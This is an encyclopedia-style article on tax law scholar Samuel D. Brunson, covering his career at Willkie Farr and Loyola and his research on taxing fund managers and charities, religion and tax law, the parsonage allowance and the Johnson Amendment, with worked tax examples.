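# Samuel D. Brunson, tax law scholar and blogger

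## Education, law practice and career at Loyola

Samuel D. Brunson is an American legal scholar who writes about the federal income tax, especially its treatment of religious bodies, charities and investors. Brunson is the Georgia Reithal Professor of Law and associate dean for academic affairs at Loyola University Chicago School of Law. Brunson wrote *God and the IRS* (2018), a book on religion and tax law, and has blogged about tax at The Surly Subgroup.

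### Basic tax terms

Tax scholars often start from the Haig-Simons definition of income, which is what a person consumes in a year plus the change in their net worth. On that definition, someone whose shares rise from $100 to $110 has $10 of income even without selling them. US law generally doesn't count the gain as income until a sale or similar event, which tax lawyers call realization.

Not all income is taxed. A deduction is an amount, such as a business expense or a gift to charity, that a taxpayer subtracts from income. An exclusion is an item that is never counted as income. An exemption frees an organization from tax on most or all of its earnings.

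Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities, churches, schools and similar organizations from income tax, and donors can usually deduct their gifts. In exchange, these organizations must devote themselves almost wholly to their charitable purposes. They may not pass their earnings to insiders or take part in campaigns for public office. They still owe the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tax on some kinds of income, and an early Brunson article was about one of them.

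### Education and practice

Brunson majored in English and minored in Portuguese at Brigham Young University, graduating magna cum laude in 2000. He earned a law degree from Columbia in 2004. According to a curriculum vitae on the website of Loyola University Chicago School of Law, he was a senior editor of the *Columbia Law Review* and an editor of the *Columbia Journal of European Law*. It also lists him as a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, an academic honor at Columbia, in all three years.

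In October 2004 Brunson joined the tax department of Willkie Farr & Gallagher, a law firm in New York. Much of the work was for mutual funds and hedge funds. Brunson drafted and reviewed the tax disclosures the funds gave investors, researched tax questions in mergers and stock offerings, and represented a client trying to settle a tax debt with the IRS for less than the full amount.

From August 2006 to August 2007, Brunson clerked for Judge George W. Miller of the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government. He drafted orders and opinions. He returned to Willkie Farr from September 2007 to June 2009, where his work included researching whether funds qualified to be taxed as mutual funds and how the law taxed various financial instruments. He also wrote tax opinions and vetted possible investments in hedge funds and in private equity funds, which buy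 stakes in private companies.

### Posts at Loyola

Brunson became an assistant professor at Loyola in July 2009, an associate professor in 2014 and a full professor in 2016. According to the legal directory Justia, Brunson was associate dean for faculty research and development from July 2022 to June 2024 and has been associate dean for academic affairs since July 2024. Brunson held the Georgia Reithal professorship by March 2023, when the *Georgia Law Review* published Brunson's *Standing on the Shoulders of LLCs* with an author's note that listed the professorship.

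Brunson's faculty profile at Loyola University Chicago School of Law lists the courses Federal Income Tax, Business Organizations, International Tax, Corporate and Partnership Tax, and Nonprofits. It gives religion and tax-exempt organizations as the main subjects of Brunson's research. An older biography on bepress, a platform for scholarly papers, instead emphasizes the research closest to Brunson's law practice, on how the income tax affects particular groups of taxpayers, especially investors and families.

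### Taxing fund managers every year

Brunson's first listed article, *Elective Taxation of Financial Instruments* (2007), came out before the move to Loyola. It proposed letting taxpayers choose among methods of taxing certain financial instruments, including mark-to-market taxation. Under that method, investors pay tax each year on the increase in the value of their investments instead of waiting until they sell (Leiserson and McGrew, *Taxing wealth by taxing investment income*, 2019). In 2010, Brunson published two articles on the method, *Taxing Investors on a Mark-to-Market Basis* and *Taxing Investment Fund Managers Using a Simplified Mark-to-Market Approach*.

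The managers' article concerns carried interest, the share of a fund's profits, usually 20%, that a manager receives for running the fund. Most US hedge funds and private equity funds are partnerships for tax purposes. A partnership pays no income tax itself. Its income passes through to the partners as the same type of income the partnership earned. A manager's share of the fund's long-term capital gains is therefore taxed as long-term capital gains, even if the manager invested no money. In 2010 the top rate on such gains was 15%, compared with 35% on salaries.

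Scholars had mostly argued about whether carried interest resembles an investor's risky stake, pay for services, or an interest-free loan from the investors. Brunson thought they should first ask why Congress taxes capital gains at a lower rate and whether those reasons apply to a fund manager. One familiar reason is to reduce lock-in, where owners keep assets they would otherwise sell because selling triggers the tax. Brunson found the reasons weak for carried interest and proposed a change under which they would not apply at all. The manager would pay tax every year, at ordinary rates, on the share of the fund's appreciation credited to the manager's account, whether or not the fund had sold anything. Selling would then trigger no extra tax on that share, so a lower rate would not be needed to prevent lock-in. Later growth on the taxed share would count as the manager's own investment return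 and could still be capital gain.

Mark-to-market taxation has two standard difficulties. Unsold assets have to be valued, and the taxpayer needs cash to pay the tax. Brunson proposed valuing the assets with the figures that funds already prepare for investors and lenders. A manager could understate those figures to save tax, but that would also make the fund less attractive to prospective investors. This valuation method works better for hedge funds, which mostly hold securities with market prices, than for private equity funds, whose companies have no market price. Brunson conceded that a manager might carry every investment at its purchase price until sale. Even then, the manager would pay tax no later than under existing law, and at the higher rate.

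To address the cash problem, Brunson used a hypothetical manager, Abby, whose fund holds $100 and earns 18% in a year. Abby receives a 2% management fee, or $2, and carried interest of $3.60. At 35%, the tax on both is $1.96, which the fee covers. The fee falls short once the return exceeds about 18.6%. At 20%, for example, the tax is $2.10, so Abby has to withdraw a little from the fund. But the example treats the whole fee as spare cash, when a real manager has to pay salaries and rent out of it. Withdrawing money is also far easier from a fund full of traded shares than from one that owns private companies, so Brunson's answer on cash, like the one on valuation, is strongest for hedge funds.

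Brunson repeated the argument for practitioners in *How to Tax Mitt Romney*, published in *Tax Notes* in 2012, when Romney, a former private equity executive, was running for president. Senator Ron Wyden later proposed mark-to-market taxation on a much larger scale. His plan would tax people with more than $1 million in income or $10 million in qualifying assets on the yearly change in value of their tradable assets. The National Taxpayers Union's *Structural Questions Abound With New Mark to Market Tax Proposal* (2019) criticized the plan. Brunson's 2010 proposal was narrower because it was for managers, and much of its defense depends on facts specific to them, namely that they already have yearly accounts and a yearly fee.

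### Charities and offshore blockers

Charities also invest in hedge funds, but they face nearly the opposite tax problem. In *Repatriating Tax-Exempt Investments* (2012), Brunson examined a rule that taxes charities on investment income they would otherwise receive tax-free and pushes them to invest through tax havens.

The rule grew out of a gift to New York University. In the 1940s benefactors gave the university the C.F. Mueller Company, then the country's largest macaroni maker, so the company's profits escaped tax. Congress responded in 1950 by taxing the "unrelated business taxable income" of exempt organizations, meaning income from a business that they regularly carry on and that is not substantially related to their purposes. It left dividends, interest and other passive income untaxed, except for certain rents on property that an organization had bought with borrowed money.

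That exception targeted sale-leasebacks. In 1945 Union College bought property from Allied Stores for $16.15 million, borrowing $16 million of the price. In such a deal the seller stays on as tenant and deducts its rent. The college pays no tax on the rent, uses most of it to repay the loan and keeps the rest. In effect it sells the use of its tax exemption. Lawyers soon designed leases that fell outside the 1950 wording, and in 1969 Congress extended the tax to debt-financed income in general. Suzanne Ross McDowell, a tax lawyer and former Treasury official, told the Senate Finance Committee in 2007 that the rules tax such income solely because the organization borrowed to acquire the property that produces it.

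Hedge funds borrow a lot, and because they are partnerships, their debt-financed income passes through to charities that invest directly. Such income does not pass through a corporation, so fund managers set up a parallel corporation, called a blocker, in a place with no corporate income tax, such as the Cayman Islands.

Suppose a charity's share of a hedge fund's income is $1 million for the year, half of it debt-financed. The figures below use today's 21% corporate tax rate (Brunson's article used the 35% rate then in effect). They exclude running costs and apply only if the United States does not tax any of the foreign corporation's income when foreigners earn it, as with gains on shares.

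| How the charity invests | Income taxed | US tax | Left for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly in the fund | $500,000 | $105,000 | $895,000 |
| Through a foreign blocker | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Through a US corporation | $1,000,000 | $210,000 | $790,000 |

The foreign corporation pays its $1 million to the charity as a dividend, which is exempt as passive income if the charity did not borrow to buy its shares in the blocker. But if the fund holds American shares that pay dividends, the United States generally taxes the foreign corporation on those dividends at a flat 30%. With $100,000 of such dividends, the blocker would pay $30,000 in tax and still save the charity $75,000. If the dividends exceeded $350,000, the charity would do better to invest directly.

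Brunson did not regard this as tax evasion, because the IRS had approved the arrangement in private rulings and a charity that generally owes no tax has no reason to hide income. He did not think borrowing itself was the problem either, since charities could already get the effect of borrowed money, untaxed, from options, swaps and some mutual funds. He proposed that Congress repeal the debt-financed income rules and that the Treasury target the sale of exemptions by making the parties report suspect deals under the tax shelter rules. A deal would be reportable if the charity bore no substantial risk of loss and could expect no significant return beyond what amounted to a fee, and if tax avoidance was a principal purpose of the taxable party. Both sides would then have to disclose the deal or face penalties, whereas the existing rules tax only the charity, which gains less from the deal than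 the taxable party does.

Some of the evidence for repeal is thin. The Treasury had once worried that borrowing would let charities do without donors. Brunson answered that between 1985 and 2004 public charities' investment income rose only from $21.9 billion to $27.8 billion in constant dollars, while contributions and grants rose from $87.6 billion to $248.6 billion. Charities as a group therefore kept relying on gifts, but these totals can't establish what a large endowment would do if it could borrow freely. Brunson also granted that repeal alone might not bring charities' money back onshore. Part of its appeal was political, because Congress could act against tax havens without hurting charities once they no longer needed blockers. Tax-exempt organizations still use blockers, and Mattingly (2020), in a *Tax Notes* report, lists avoiding unrelated business taxable income among the reasons.

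### Mutual fund investors

In *Mutual Funds, Fairness, and the Income Gap*, Brunson (2013) argued that the tax law treats people of ordinary means, who invest through mutual funds, worse than the rich. A mutual fund avoids corporate tax on the gains it distributes, and its shareholders pay the tax instead. An investor who buys a fund share for $100 just before the fund distributes $10 of earlier gains ends up with $10 in cash and a share worth $90. The investor is no richer but owes tax on the $10. Brunson called this "forced realization income" and pointed out that wealthy investors can use other strategies to avoid it. He proposed letting low- and middle-income taxpayers exclude 10% of their capital gain dividends each year. The remedy is rough because, at a 15% rate, it would cut the tax in this example only from $1.50 to $1.35, and it would give the same relief to an investor whose dividends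 reflected real gains.

Two years later, in *The Taxation of RICs*, Brunson returned to the structure of the tax rules for regulated investment companies, the tax code's term for mutual funds and similar funds. He proposed exempting the fund and taxing shareholders only when they realized income or gain, with an interest charge for the delay. Shareholders could avoid the interest charge by electing mark-to-market taxation.

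### Decentralized autonomous organizations

*Standing on the Shoulders of LLCs*, Brunson's 2023 article on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), is also about letting taxpayers choose. DAOs are groups that run themselves through software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and their members vote with digital tokens. The first dates from 2016, and Brunson counted thousands by the time he wrote the article. They try to close the gap between a business's owners and its managers.

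The title refers to the limited liability company, an earlier new kind of business that Wyoming created in 1977. *Wyoming's Newest Contribution To Philanthropic Planning* (Woehrle, 2024) recounts that the IRS did not rule until 1988 that a company formed under the Wyoming law would be taxed as a partnership. Classification then depended on how closely a business resembled a corporation. Since 1997, "check-the-box" regulations have let most unincorporated businesses choose how they are taxed. A business with two or more owners is taxed as a partnership unless it elects to be taxed as a corporation. Brunson argued that this choice had "futureproofed" the law, so that a DAO can settle its tax status without resembling any older kind of business.

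The harder part is meeting a partnership's tax obligations. A DAO that is a partnership has to file a yearly return and report each partner's share of the income to that partner and the IRS. To do so, it needs to know who its partners are, but many DAOs know their members only by their blockchain addresses.

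## Research on religion and tax law

The federal income tax treats either one person or a married couple as the taxpayer, and it is designed for people who own what they earn. In articles from 2013 and 2016, Brunson asked how the law should tax religious groups that live differently.

### Polygamous families

In *Taxing Polygamy*, Brunson (2013) considered how polygamous families would pay tax if a state recognized their marriages. Every state prohibited polygamy, but estimates he collected put the number of polygamists in the United States in 2013 at up to 150,000, most of them fundamentalist Mormons or Muslims. He favored decriminalizing polygamy but took no position on legalizing it.

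Joint returns pose a difficulty for polygamous families. Tax rates rise with income, and a married couple filing jointly usually gets wider brackets than a single person. In 2013, the 15% bracket ended at $36,250 of taxable income for a single person and $72,500 for a couple. Four spouses sharing a couple's brackets would soon reach the higher rates. Brunson used the example of the fictional family in the television series *Big Love*, a husband and three wives, with $25,000 of taxable income each. They would owe $16,858 on one joint return, while four single people with the same incomes would owe $13,216 in total.

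Widening the brackets for each extra spouse creates new problems. A couple's brackets are twice as wide as a single person's at low incomes but hardly wider at high ones. If Congress extended those ratios to four spouses, the 25% bracket would end at a higher income than the 33% bracket. Families could also save tax by adding a spouse who earned nothing.

Brunson's preferred solution was to abolish joint returns. Everyone would file alone, so marriage would no longer change anyone's tax rates. Couples with one main earner would pay more. A couple with $100,000 of taxable income, all earned by one spouse, would owe $21,293 instead of $16,858. Brunson would still have ignored everyday gifts and services between spouses for tax purposes, so Congress would need a rule to stop spouses from moving investments to whichever of them paid the lower rate.

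Most commentators thought Congress would keep joint filing, so Brunson also offered a fallback called balkanized filing. The husband would file a joint return with each wife and divide his own income equally among the returns. If the family filed *n* returns, the width of each bracket would be an ordinary couple's multiplied by (*n* + 1)/(2*n*). The *Big Love* family would file three returns, with brackets two-thirds of the usual width. Each return would have $33,333 of income and $4,405 of tax, for a total of $13,215, within a dollar of the tax on four single people. The totals differ more at higher incomes, where a couple's brackets are less than twice as wide as a single person's. A wife could also cut the family's tax by giving a bond to another wife in a lower bracket.

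Brunson saw the difficulty of applying joint filing to polygamous families as another reason to abolish joint returns. But a rule that fails a small minority can still suit almost every family, so the case for abolition rests mostly on older objections, such as the high tax rate that a couple's lower earner pays from the first dollar of wages.

### Communal groups

Religious communities that hold all property in common fit the income tax badly for another reason. Their members own little or nothing separately, but the communities run businesses, so the communities do not belong wholly outside the tax system as churches and charities do. Congress eventually wrote section 501(d) of the tax code for them. The community pays no income tax, but each member pays tax on a proportional share of its income, whether or not the member receives any of it. If a community of 50 people earned $1 million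 and kept it all in the common treasury, each member would report $20,000 of income.

In *Taxing Utopia*, Brunson (2016) defended this arrangement, which 217 groups used in 2015, but wanted Congress to open it to secular communes, which are in the same economic position. He also wanted clearer definitions in the rule, which is only about a hundred words long. In a 1986 Tax Court case, the IRS argued unsuccessfully that members had to take a vow of poverty.

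Brunson's other complaint was about the public policy doctrine, under which an organization that violates fundamental public policy cannot be tax-exempt as a charity. In 2013 the IRS relied on it to deny section 501(d) treatment to a polygamous group. Courts had taken the doctrine from the law of charitable trusts in a case about racially segregated private schools. They reasoned that the schools' exemption and their donors' deductions amounted to government support. Brunson replied that section 501(d) is an exemption mainly in name and works much like partnership taxation.

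### *God and the IRS*

In *God and the IRS* (2018), Brunson turned from particular groups to religious accommodation as a whole, meaning changes or exceptions to general laws that make room for religious practice. The book opens with Kent Hovind, a creationist minister who ran a dinosaur theme park in Florida and filed no federal tax returns from 1989 to 1996. Hovind argued that everything he owned belonged to God and that he should not owe tax on money earned doing God's work. Brunson rejected this argument but acknowledged that tax law does treat some religious people differently.

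Brunson argues that Congress, the IRS and the courts have made these religious exceptions one at a time, without any common principle. The rules for ministers, Muslim homeowners and religious communes are unrelated to one another. According to the summary of the introduction to *God and the IRS*, one result is that nobody can predict whether a new religious practice will qualify, which encourages tax protestors to claim their own exceptions.

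The Constitution leaves policymakers to decide whether tax law should accommodate a religious practice. The First Amendment protects the free exercise of religion and forbids the government from establishing one, but courts have held that the need for revenue is compelling enough that the government does not have to accommodate practices that conflict with tax law. When Congress or the IRS accommodates one anyway, opponents can seldom show the personal injury they need to sue. Brunson wanted policymakers to start from horizontal equity, the principle that people in similar economic positions should pay similar tax. Under this principle, differences of belief or conscience generally do not count as economic differences.

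In the last chapter, *A Framework for Religious Tax Accommodation*, Brunson gives policymakers three questions to answer in order:

1. Does a person's religion lead them to act in a way that puts them at a tax disadvantage?
2. If so, what accommodation would leave them in about the same after-tax position as people without that religious constraint?
3. Is there some outside reason for the tax law not to provide it?

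Many Muslims believe that their religion forbids paying interest, and some buy a home through a company that purchases it and resells it to them at a markup, paid over time. If one such buyer pays $10,000 of markup in a year and a neighbor deducts $10,000 of mortgage interest, the neighbor saves $2,200 at a 22% tax rate. If the law did not treat the markup as interest, the Muslim buyer would pay $2,200 more tax on much the same purchase, for a religious reason. Letting the buyer deduct the markup would remove the difference, but exempting the buyer's salary would go much too far. Policymakers would then have to check for other objections, such as whether other buyers could relabel nondeductible costs as markup.

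Communal groups also have a real tax disadvantage to correct. Before 2018, a corporation's tax rate reached the mid-thirties once its income passed $75,000, while an individual in 2017 did not pay a comparable rate until income passed about $417,000. A commune taxed as a corporation could therefore have paid a high earner's rate on the combined income of many people who each lived on very little. Taxing members on their shares of the income avoids this. Hovind's claim, by contrast, fails at the outset because his belief that God owned his money did not reduce the amount he had.

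The framework is most useful when a religious practice closely resembles a secular one, as charging a markup resembles charging interest. It gives less guidance when people disagree about the right comparison, and the search for outside reasons could bring back the case-by-case politics that Brunson criticized. He also limited the book almost entirely to individuals and left the tax exemption of churches to other work.

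Brunson returned to objections of conscience in *Leave Your Conscience at the Court*, an essay on religious tax protest before and after the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. It begins with the Quakers, who could disown members for joining the military.

### The parsonage allowance

The parsonage allowance lets ministers exclude employer-provided housing, or pay designated for housing, from taxable income. Brunson discussed it in the 2018 book and in a 2021 article about the court case that upheld it.

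The modern income tax, which dates from 1913, covered pay in any form. The Treasury soon let some workers, including hospital staff who had to be on call at all hours, exclude employer-provided housing from their income if it was for the employer's convenience. In 1921 the Treasury ruled that clergy did not qualify, but Congress overrode the ruling the same year. In 1954 Congress extended the exclusion to cash allowances. In the book's chapter *Housing Clergy*, Brunson (2018) explains this extension as an attempt to treat richer and poorer churches equally, since not every church could provide a house.

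Suppose a minister and a lay employee each earn $100,000, and the minister's church designates $25,000 of the pay for housing. The minister can exclude the $25,000 from income by spending it on a home with a fair rental value of at least that much. At an assumed marginal rate of 22%, the minister owes $5,500 less income tax than the lay employee, even if both spend the same amount on housing. The minister still owes self-employment tax on the $25,000. Lay employees can exclude housing only if the employer provides the housing itself, on its business premises and for its own convenience, and requires them to live there.

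The cash allowance is hard to justify under Brunson's framework. Ministers who rent or buy homes with their pay do what most employees do, so the allowance offsets no obvious religious disadvantage. In 1984 the Treasury proposed repealing the whole exclusion, partly because wealthy clergy benefited most from it.

Opinion is divided on whether the allowance is constitutional. In *God Is My Roommate*, Brunson (2021) cited the law professor Edward Zelinsky, who considered it poor tax policy but constitutional, because it keeps church and state from becoming entangled. Adam Chodorow, another law professor, thought it unconstitutional because it singles out religious workers for a benefit. Ellen Aprill suggested avoiding the problem by giving the benefit to certain employees of any nonprofit who must be available for emergencies.

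The first serious constitutional challenge arose by accident from an IRS dispute over the housing allowance of Rick Warren, a California pastor whose church designated $80,000 of his $100,000 salary for housing in 1996. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked law professor Erwin Chemerinsky to address whether the allowance was constitutional. In 2002, Congress passed a law that let Warren keep his past exclusions but limited future ones to a home's fair rental value, and the parties dropped the case.

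The Freedom From Religion Foundation, which campaigns for the separation of church and state, sued in 2011. It won in the district court, but in 2014 the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case because the foundation's leaders had never claimed the allowance and so had not been denied it. The foundation then designated part of its leaders' pay for housing, and they filed for refunds. The IRS paid the first, for 2013, but refused the one for 2012 after they pointed out that they were not clergy. The refusal allowed them to sue again, in *Gaylor v. Mnuchin*. The district court again held the cash allowance unconstitutional, and in 2019 the Seventh Circuit reversed.

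The Seventh Circuit applied two tests. Under the first, from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), courts examine a law's purpose, its effect on religion and the entanglement it causes between church and state. The second, which the Seventh Circuit called the historical significance test, came from a 2014 Supreme Court decision about prayers at town meetings. Under this test, courts should respect a practice that the Constitution's framers accepted and that has survived since. The Seventh Circuit found support in two centuries of property tax exemptions for churches.

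Brunson disputed this history. Many states had taxed parsonages for long periods. The Illinois legislature exempted them in 1905, but two years later the state's supreme court held that a pastor's family home was not used exclusively for religious purposes. The legislature tried again in 1957, but the court did not agree that parsonages could qualify until 1983. In the District of Columbia, where the First Amendment applied directly, officials taxed church property for five years in the 1870s. Ohio, Pennsylvania and Utah still did not exempt parsonages when Brunson wrote.

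He also thought the court had chosen the wrong history. The ban on establishing religion did not bind the states until 1947, so their earlier exemptions reveal little about what it permits. Property tax exemptions generally cover homes that churches own, but *Gaylor* was about cash that ministers spend on their own homes. Congress did not exclude these cash allowances from income until 1954. A Federalist Society article defending the allowance begins with the claim that Congress has excluded the value of ministers' homes for almost a century, which is true only of parsonages.

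Brunson's criticism undermines the court's reasoning more than its result. He granted that the history does not prove the allowance unconstitutional either, and he addressed the *Lemon* half of the decision only in a footnote. He advised courts to avoid the historical test because lawyers and judges tend to be poor historians. The Supreme Court later took the opposite approach in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), abandoning *Lemon* and telling courts to look to historical practices and understandings.

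### The special status of churches

Brunson and the tax scholar Philip Hackney wrote *A More Capacious Conception of Church*, an essay about churches, which *God and the IRS* had left aside. Unlike most charities, churches do not have to apply for tax exemption or file a yearly return, and strict procedures limit when the IRS may audit them. The abstract for a March 2023 presentation of the essay acknowledges that there are good reasons to keep the tax authorities at a distance from churches.

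Brunson and Hackney (2023), in *A More Capacious Concept of Church*, argued that special treatment for churches often just shifts the government's entanglement with religion elsewhere. If only churches get these protections, the IRS has to decide which groups are churches. The protections also make churches attractive to people looking for a tax shelter or a cover for political activity, including the election campaigning that the law forbids charities to do. Brunson and Hackney called the balance Congress has struck "problematic but justifiable". They suggested precautions for churches rather than a new law.

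In the book chapter *Go Tell It [to the IRS]*, Brunson looked at churches that do business. He found that Americans uneasy about such businesses have repeatedly used tax law to express their disapproval, and that some have sued to make churches conform to their own moral views. The IRS has generally avoided fights with churches over commerce.

### Mormon tax history

One of the oldest disputes of this kind concerned tithing, the contributions that members make to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, traditionally a tenth of their income. After Congress enacted the first federal income tax during the Civil War, officials had to decide whether the church's tithing receipts were taxable. Brunson (2019), in *Mormon Profit*, presented the dispute as part of a larger struggle between the federal government and the Mormons in Utah, led by Brigham Young.

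Mormon control of local government had for years protected polygamists from prosecution. In a related chapter, Brunson described how federal officials tried to regain authority over the territory, and how John P. Taggart became Utah's assessor of internal revenue as part of that effort. The government began to prosecute polygamists successfully only after a new law in 1874, so the tax dispute began while its main legal means of acting against the church was still weak. Church leaders answered the tax claim with increasingly sophisticated legal arguments and planned how to arrange the church's affairs around the tax if those arguments failed. In Brunson's account, the income tax threatened to change the church fundamentally.

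Brunson covered a longer period in *Between the Temple and the Tax Collector* (University of Illinois Press, 2025). According to a profile by Loyola University Chicago, he argues that the wall between church and state is porous and that the state and taxpayers influence each other. In the tithing dispute, for example, church leaders rethought how they handled money because of the government's claim, and they contested how officials read the law.

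*How Did Taxes Shape Mormonism*, a From the Desk interview with Brunson, begins before the Mormon church existed. In the early United States, tax exemptions often went to established churches, while dissenting groups had to pay. According to the interview's introduction, tax policy helped create the religious competition in which Joseph Smith, the church's founder, grew up. The introduction also connects taxes with the church's first temple, in Kirtland, Ohio, and with the present treatment of temples, tithing and missionary work. For the earliest period, the claim is more plausible as a description of Smith's surroundings than as an explanation of his visions, since many Americans lived under the same tax laws and did not found churches.

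*Taxes Tithes and Theology*, Wayfare's review of the book, opens with the difficulty of interesting readers in the subject and says that even lawyers regard tax professors as "a breed apart". Brunson had tried to overcome that difficulty in *God and the IRS* by building it around stories of individual taxpayers. His next planned book is about tariffs and religion.

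## Research on how tax law regulates charities

Brunson has also studied what the IRS can do when a charity, religious or not, violates the conditions of its tax exemption. According to his faculty profile at Loyola University Chicago School of Law, he researches how the income tax "both regulates and fails to regulate" exempt organizations. The main penalty is revoking the exemption, which Brunson considers too harsh to work well, especially against charities that take part in elections.

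### Why the IRS rarely revokes exemptions

The ban on political campaigning by charities, also called the Johnson Amendment, dates from 1954, when Senator Lyndon Johnson proposed adding 27 words to a tax bill. Johnson did not explain their purpose, and Congress held no hearings on them. Charities may lobby on legislation to a limited extent, but endorsing even one candidate disqualifies them from tax exemption.

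Brunson (2025), in *A New Johnson Amendment*, found that the most convincing justification for barring charities from campaigning is that the government should not subsidize campaigns. A donor in the 37% bracket who deducts a $100 gift saves $37 in tax, so the government in effect pays $37 of the gift. If the charity spends the gift on a campaign, revoking its tax exemption does not recover the $37, because gifts made before the violation stay deductible. Revocation does end the subsidy for the charity's later work, such as running a school, and many charities could not survive without that subsidy.

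The IRS gains little from revoking a charity's tax exemption. A charity that closes has no income to tax, and one that carries on can deduct its costs like a business. The IRS also risks a political fight. In 2013 a government report found that it had held up applications from conservative-sounding groups, which led to congressional hearings and an FBI investigation. It later emerged that the IRS had held up applications from liberal groups too.

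In 2004 and 2006 the IRS selected 210 organizations that others had referred to it for campaigning. It revoked four exemptions for political activity and recommended revoking two more. Brunson knew of only one court case in which a church had lost its exemption for campaigning. The church, Branch Ministries, had published an advertisement against Bill Clinton, and a federal appeals court upheld the revocation in 2000.

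The IRS can also tax a charity's political spending at 10%, or at 100% if the charity does not correct it. This tax is in addition to revocation. It has little effect on an endorsement in a sermon because the church spends almost nothing to make it.

### From a lighter penalty to enforcement

Brunson presented a working paper, *Rethinking Public Charities and Political Speech*, in 2010. In it, he found the justifications for the ban on political campaigning by public charities unconvincing, along with the arguments against it. According to the abstract on TaxProf Blog, he wanted the debate about the ban that Congress had skipped in 1954.

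A year later, in *Reigning in Charities*, Brunson turned to a penalty short of revocation as a way to enforce the prohibition. He called revocation "draconian, even where the infraction is minor or unintentional".

By 2020 Brunson had proposed a penalty for campaigning based on a charity's audience instead of its spending. According to *Fixing the Johnson Amendment*, by the law professor Leff (2020), each donor to a charity that campaigned would owe a percentage of the value of that year's deduction. For an endorsement in church, the percentage would be the number of people present divided by the number of donors during the year, so 50 listeners and 500 donors would make it 10 percent. Donors would owe the penalty even if the endorsement cost nothing to make. Leff considered this perhaps the most creative reform proposal but too limited.

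In *Dear IRS, It Is Time to Enforce the Campaigning Prohibition*, Brunson (2016) urged the IRS to enforce the existing ban on campaigning by charities, even against churches. No taxpayer has standing to challenge the agency's inaction in court, so nothing outside the IRS forces it to act. Brunson argued that this inaction harmed the rule of law, taxpayers and the churches themselves. He thought the time was right to start enforcing the ban because violations had become much cheaper to find. After the Supreme Court let corporations spend money on elections in *Citizens United* (2010), the ban was perhaps the last regulation keeping charities out of campaigns.

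### Removing the subsidy instead

By 2025 Brunson saw *Citizens United* as a threat to the prohibition on campaigning by charities. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court had upheld the limits on lobbying by charities, reasoning that Congress need not subsidize speech. Three justices added that the limits were constitutional only because a charity could lobby through a sister organization exempt under section 501(c)(4), whose donors cannot deduct their gifts.

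In *Citizens United*, however, the Court rejected the idea that a corporation could speak adequately through a political action committee, because the committee was a separate association with burdensome rules. Brunson drew the same conclusion about sister organizations, reasoning that the government could not silence one person merely because that person's spouse remained free to speak. A section 501(c)(4) organization also cannot make campaigning its primary activity. Brunson concluded that the prohibition very likely violates the First Amendment.

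This reversed the practical advice from 2016. If the IRS revoked more exemptions, more charities could challenge the prohibition in court and might win. Brunson therefore wanted Congress to replace the prohibition.

In *Challenging the Johnson Amendment*, Leff (2024) credited Brunson with a deep influence on his work and argued that the IRS's interpretation of the prohibition is unconstitutional. Leff thought a sister organization could be enough to make the prohibition constitutional if the charity's board could adopt an endorsement and the sister organization could publish it in the charity's name. IRS guidance appears to forbid this. The two scholars' views are otherwise close, but Leff thinks the IRS could fix the constitutional problem by changing its guidance, while Brunson thinks it would take a new law.

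Under Brunson's replacement, a charity could endorse candidates and keep its exemption, but its donors would lose part of their deductions. The charity would calculate what share of its yearly spending went to campaigning and report that share to its donors and the IRS. To avoid reducing its donors' deductions, it could either promise before the year began not to campaign or pay tax on its campaign spending at the top individual rate. The table shows the results for a charity that spends $100,000 in a year, $10,000 of it on endorsements.

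| What the charity does | What donors can deduct | What the charity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no special choice | 90% of each gift | No tax |
| Pays the tax itself | The full gift | $3,700 in tax, at 37% |
| Promises not to campaign, then does | The full gift, if made before the violation | At least $1,000 in excise tax and loss of exemption |

The proposal is more proportionate than others Leff reviewed, which would deny donors their whole deduction if a charity campaigned at all. But a charity that gets most of its revenue from fees would pay more by covering the tax itself than its donors would save. In 2012, private contributions supplied just under 13% of public charities' revenue. If the charity in the table received $13,000 in gifts, its donors would lose $1,300 in deductions, worth at most $481 to them, and the charity would have to pay $3,700 to prevent that loss.

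Brunson wanted charities to count the full value of an endorsement, not just what it cost to make, but he conceded that there is probably no objective way to value a pastor's statement in a sermon. Churches would also have to start calculating and reporting their spending.

Brunson deliberately made the paperwork burdensome to discourage charities from entering politics. He expected courts to uphold the new rules easily because they only withdraw a subsidy. A charity could argue that the deliberate burden itself penalizes speech, much as the Court in *Citizens United* objected to the burdens on political action committees.

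Brunson also considered whether rich donors would use charities to pass money to candidates. These donors would lose the tax advantage, and existing law would still limit charities to an insubstantial amount of activity outside their exempt purposes. Courts have accepted less than 5% and rejected 16% to 20%. Brunson suggested setting a clear limit.

### The prohibition in 2026

Congress has not adopted Brunson's proposal, and the IRS has stopped defending the prohibition as it applies to churches. In 2024, National Religious Broadcasters, another religious nonprofit and two churches sued over the prohibition. In July 2025, the IRS agreed to a court order that would have let leaders of the two churches discuss candidates with their congregations. Americans United, which supports the separation of church and state, tried to join the case to defend the prohibition, but the court refused, according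 to the group's *National Religious Broadcasters et al. v. Long*.

On March 31, 2026, a federal court in Texas dismissed the case without approving the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*, the court lacked jurisdiction under the Tax Anti-Injunction Act and the Declaratory Judgment Act. Brunson had cited the same two laws to explain why a charity normally must lose or be denied an exemption before it can challenge the prohibition.

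The plaintiffs appealed. In a September 21 brief, the Justice Department argued that denying tax exemption to congregations for endorsing candidates violates their constitutional rights (Brumley, 2026, *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court*). The prohibition remains law, but the IRS is not litigating cases under it, according to Hamill (2026, *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?*). Before the November midterm elections, the pastor of a New Mexico megachurch publicly backed two Republican candidates (Christianity Daily, 2026, *Megachurch Pastor’s Political Endorsements Renew Debate Over Johnson Amendment*).

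An exception only for churches raises its own constitutional problem. *Solving One Problem, Creating Another*, a law journal article that cites Brunson, argues that the proposed court order would have favored religious viewpoints and kept secular charities silent. Brunson's plan avoids this problem by treating all charities alike.

The Campaign Legal Center (2026) defended the existing law in response to a draft government report that recommended repeal. It argued that the prohibition is a lawful condition on a subsidy and that repeal would lead to large amounts of secret election spending by religious charities. Brunson's plan would only partly address the second concern, because donors would learn how much a charity spent on campaigning, but voters would not necessarily learn who had paid for it.

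### The public policy doctrine

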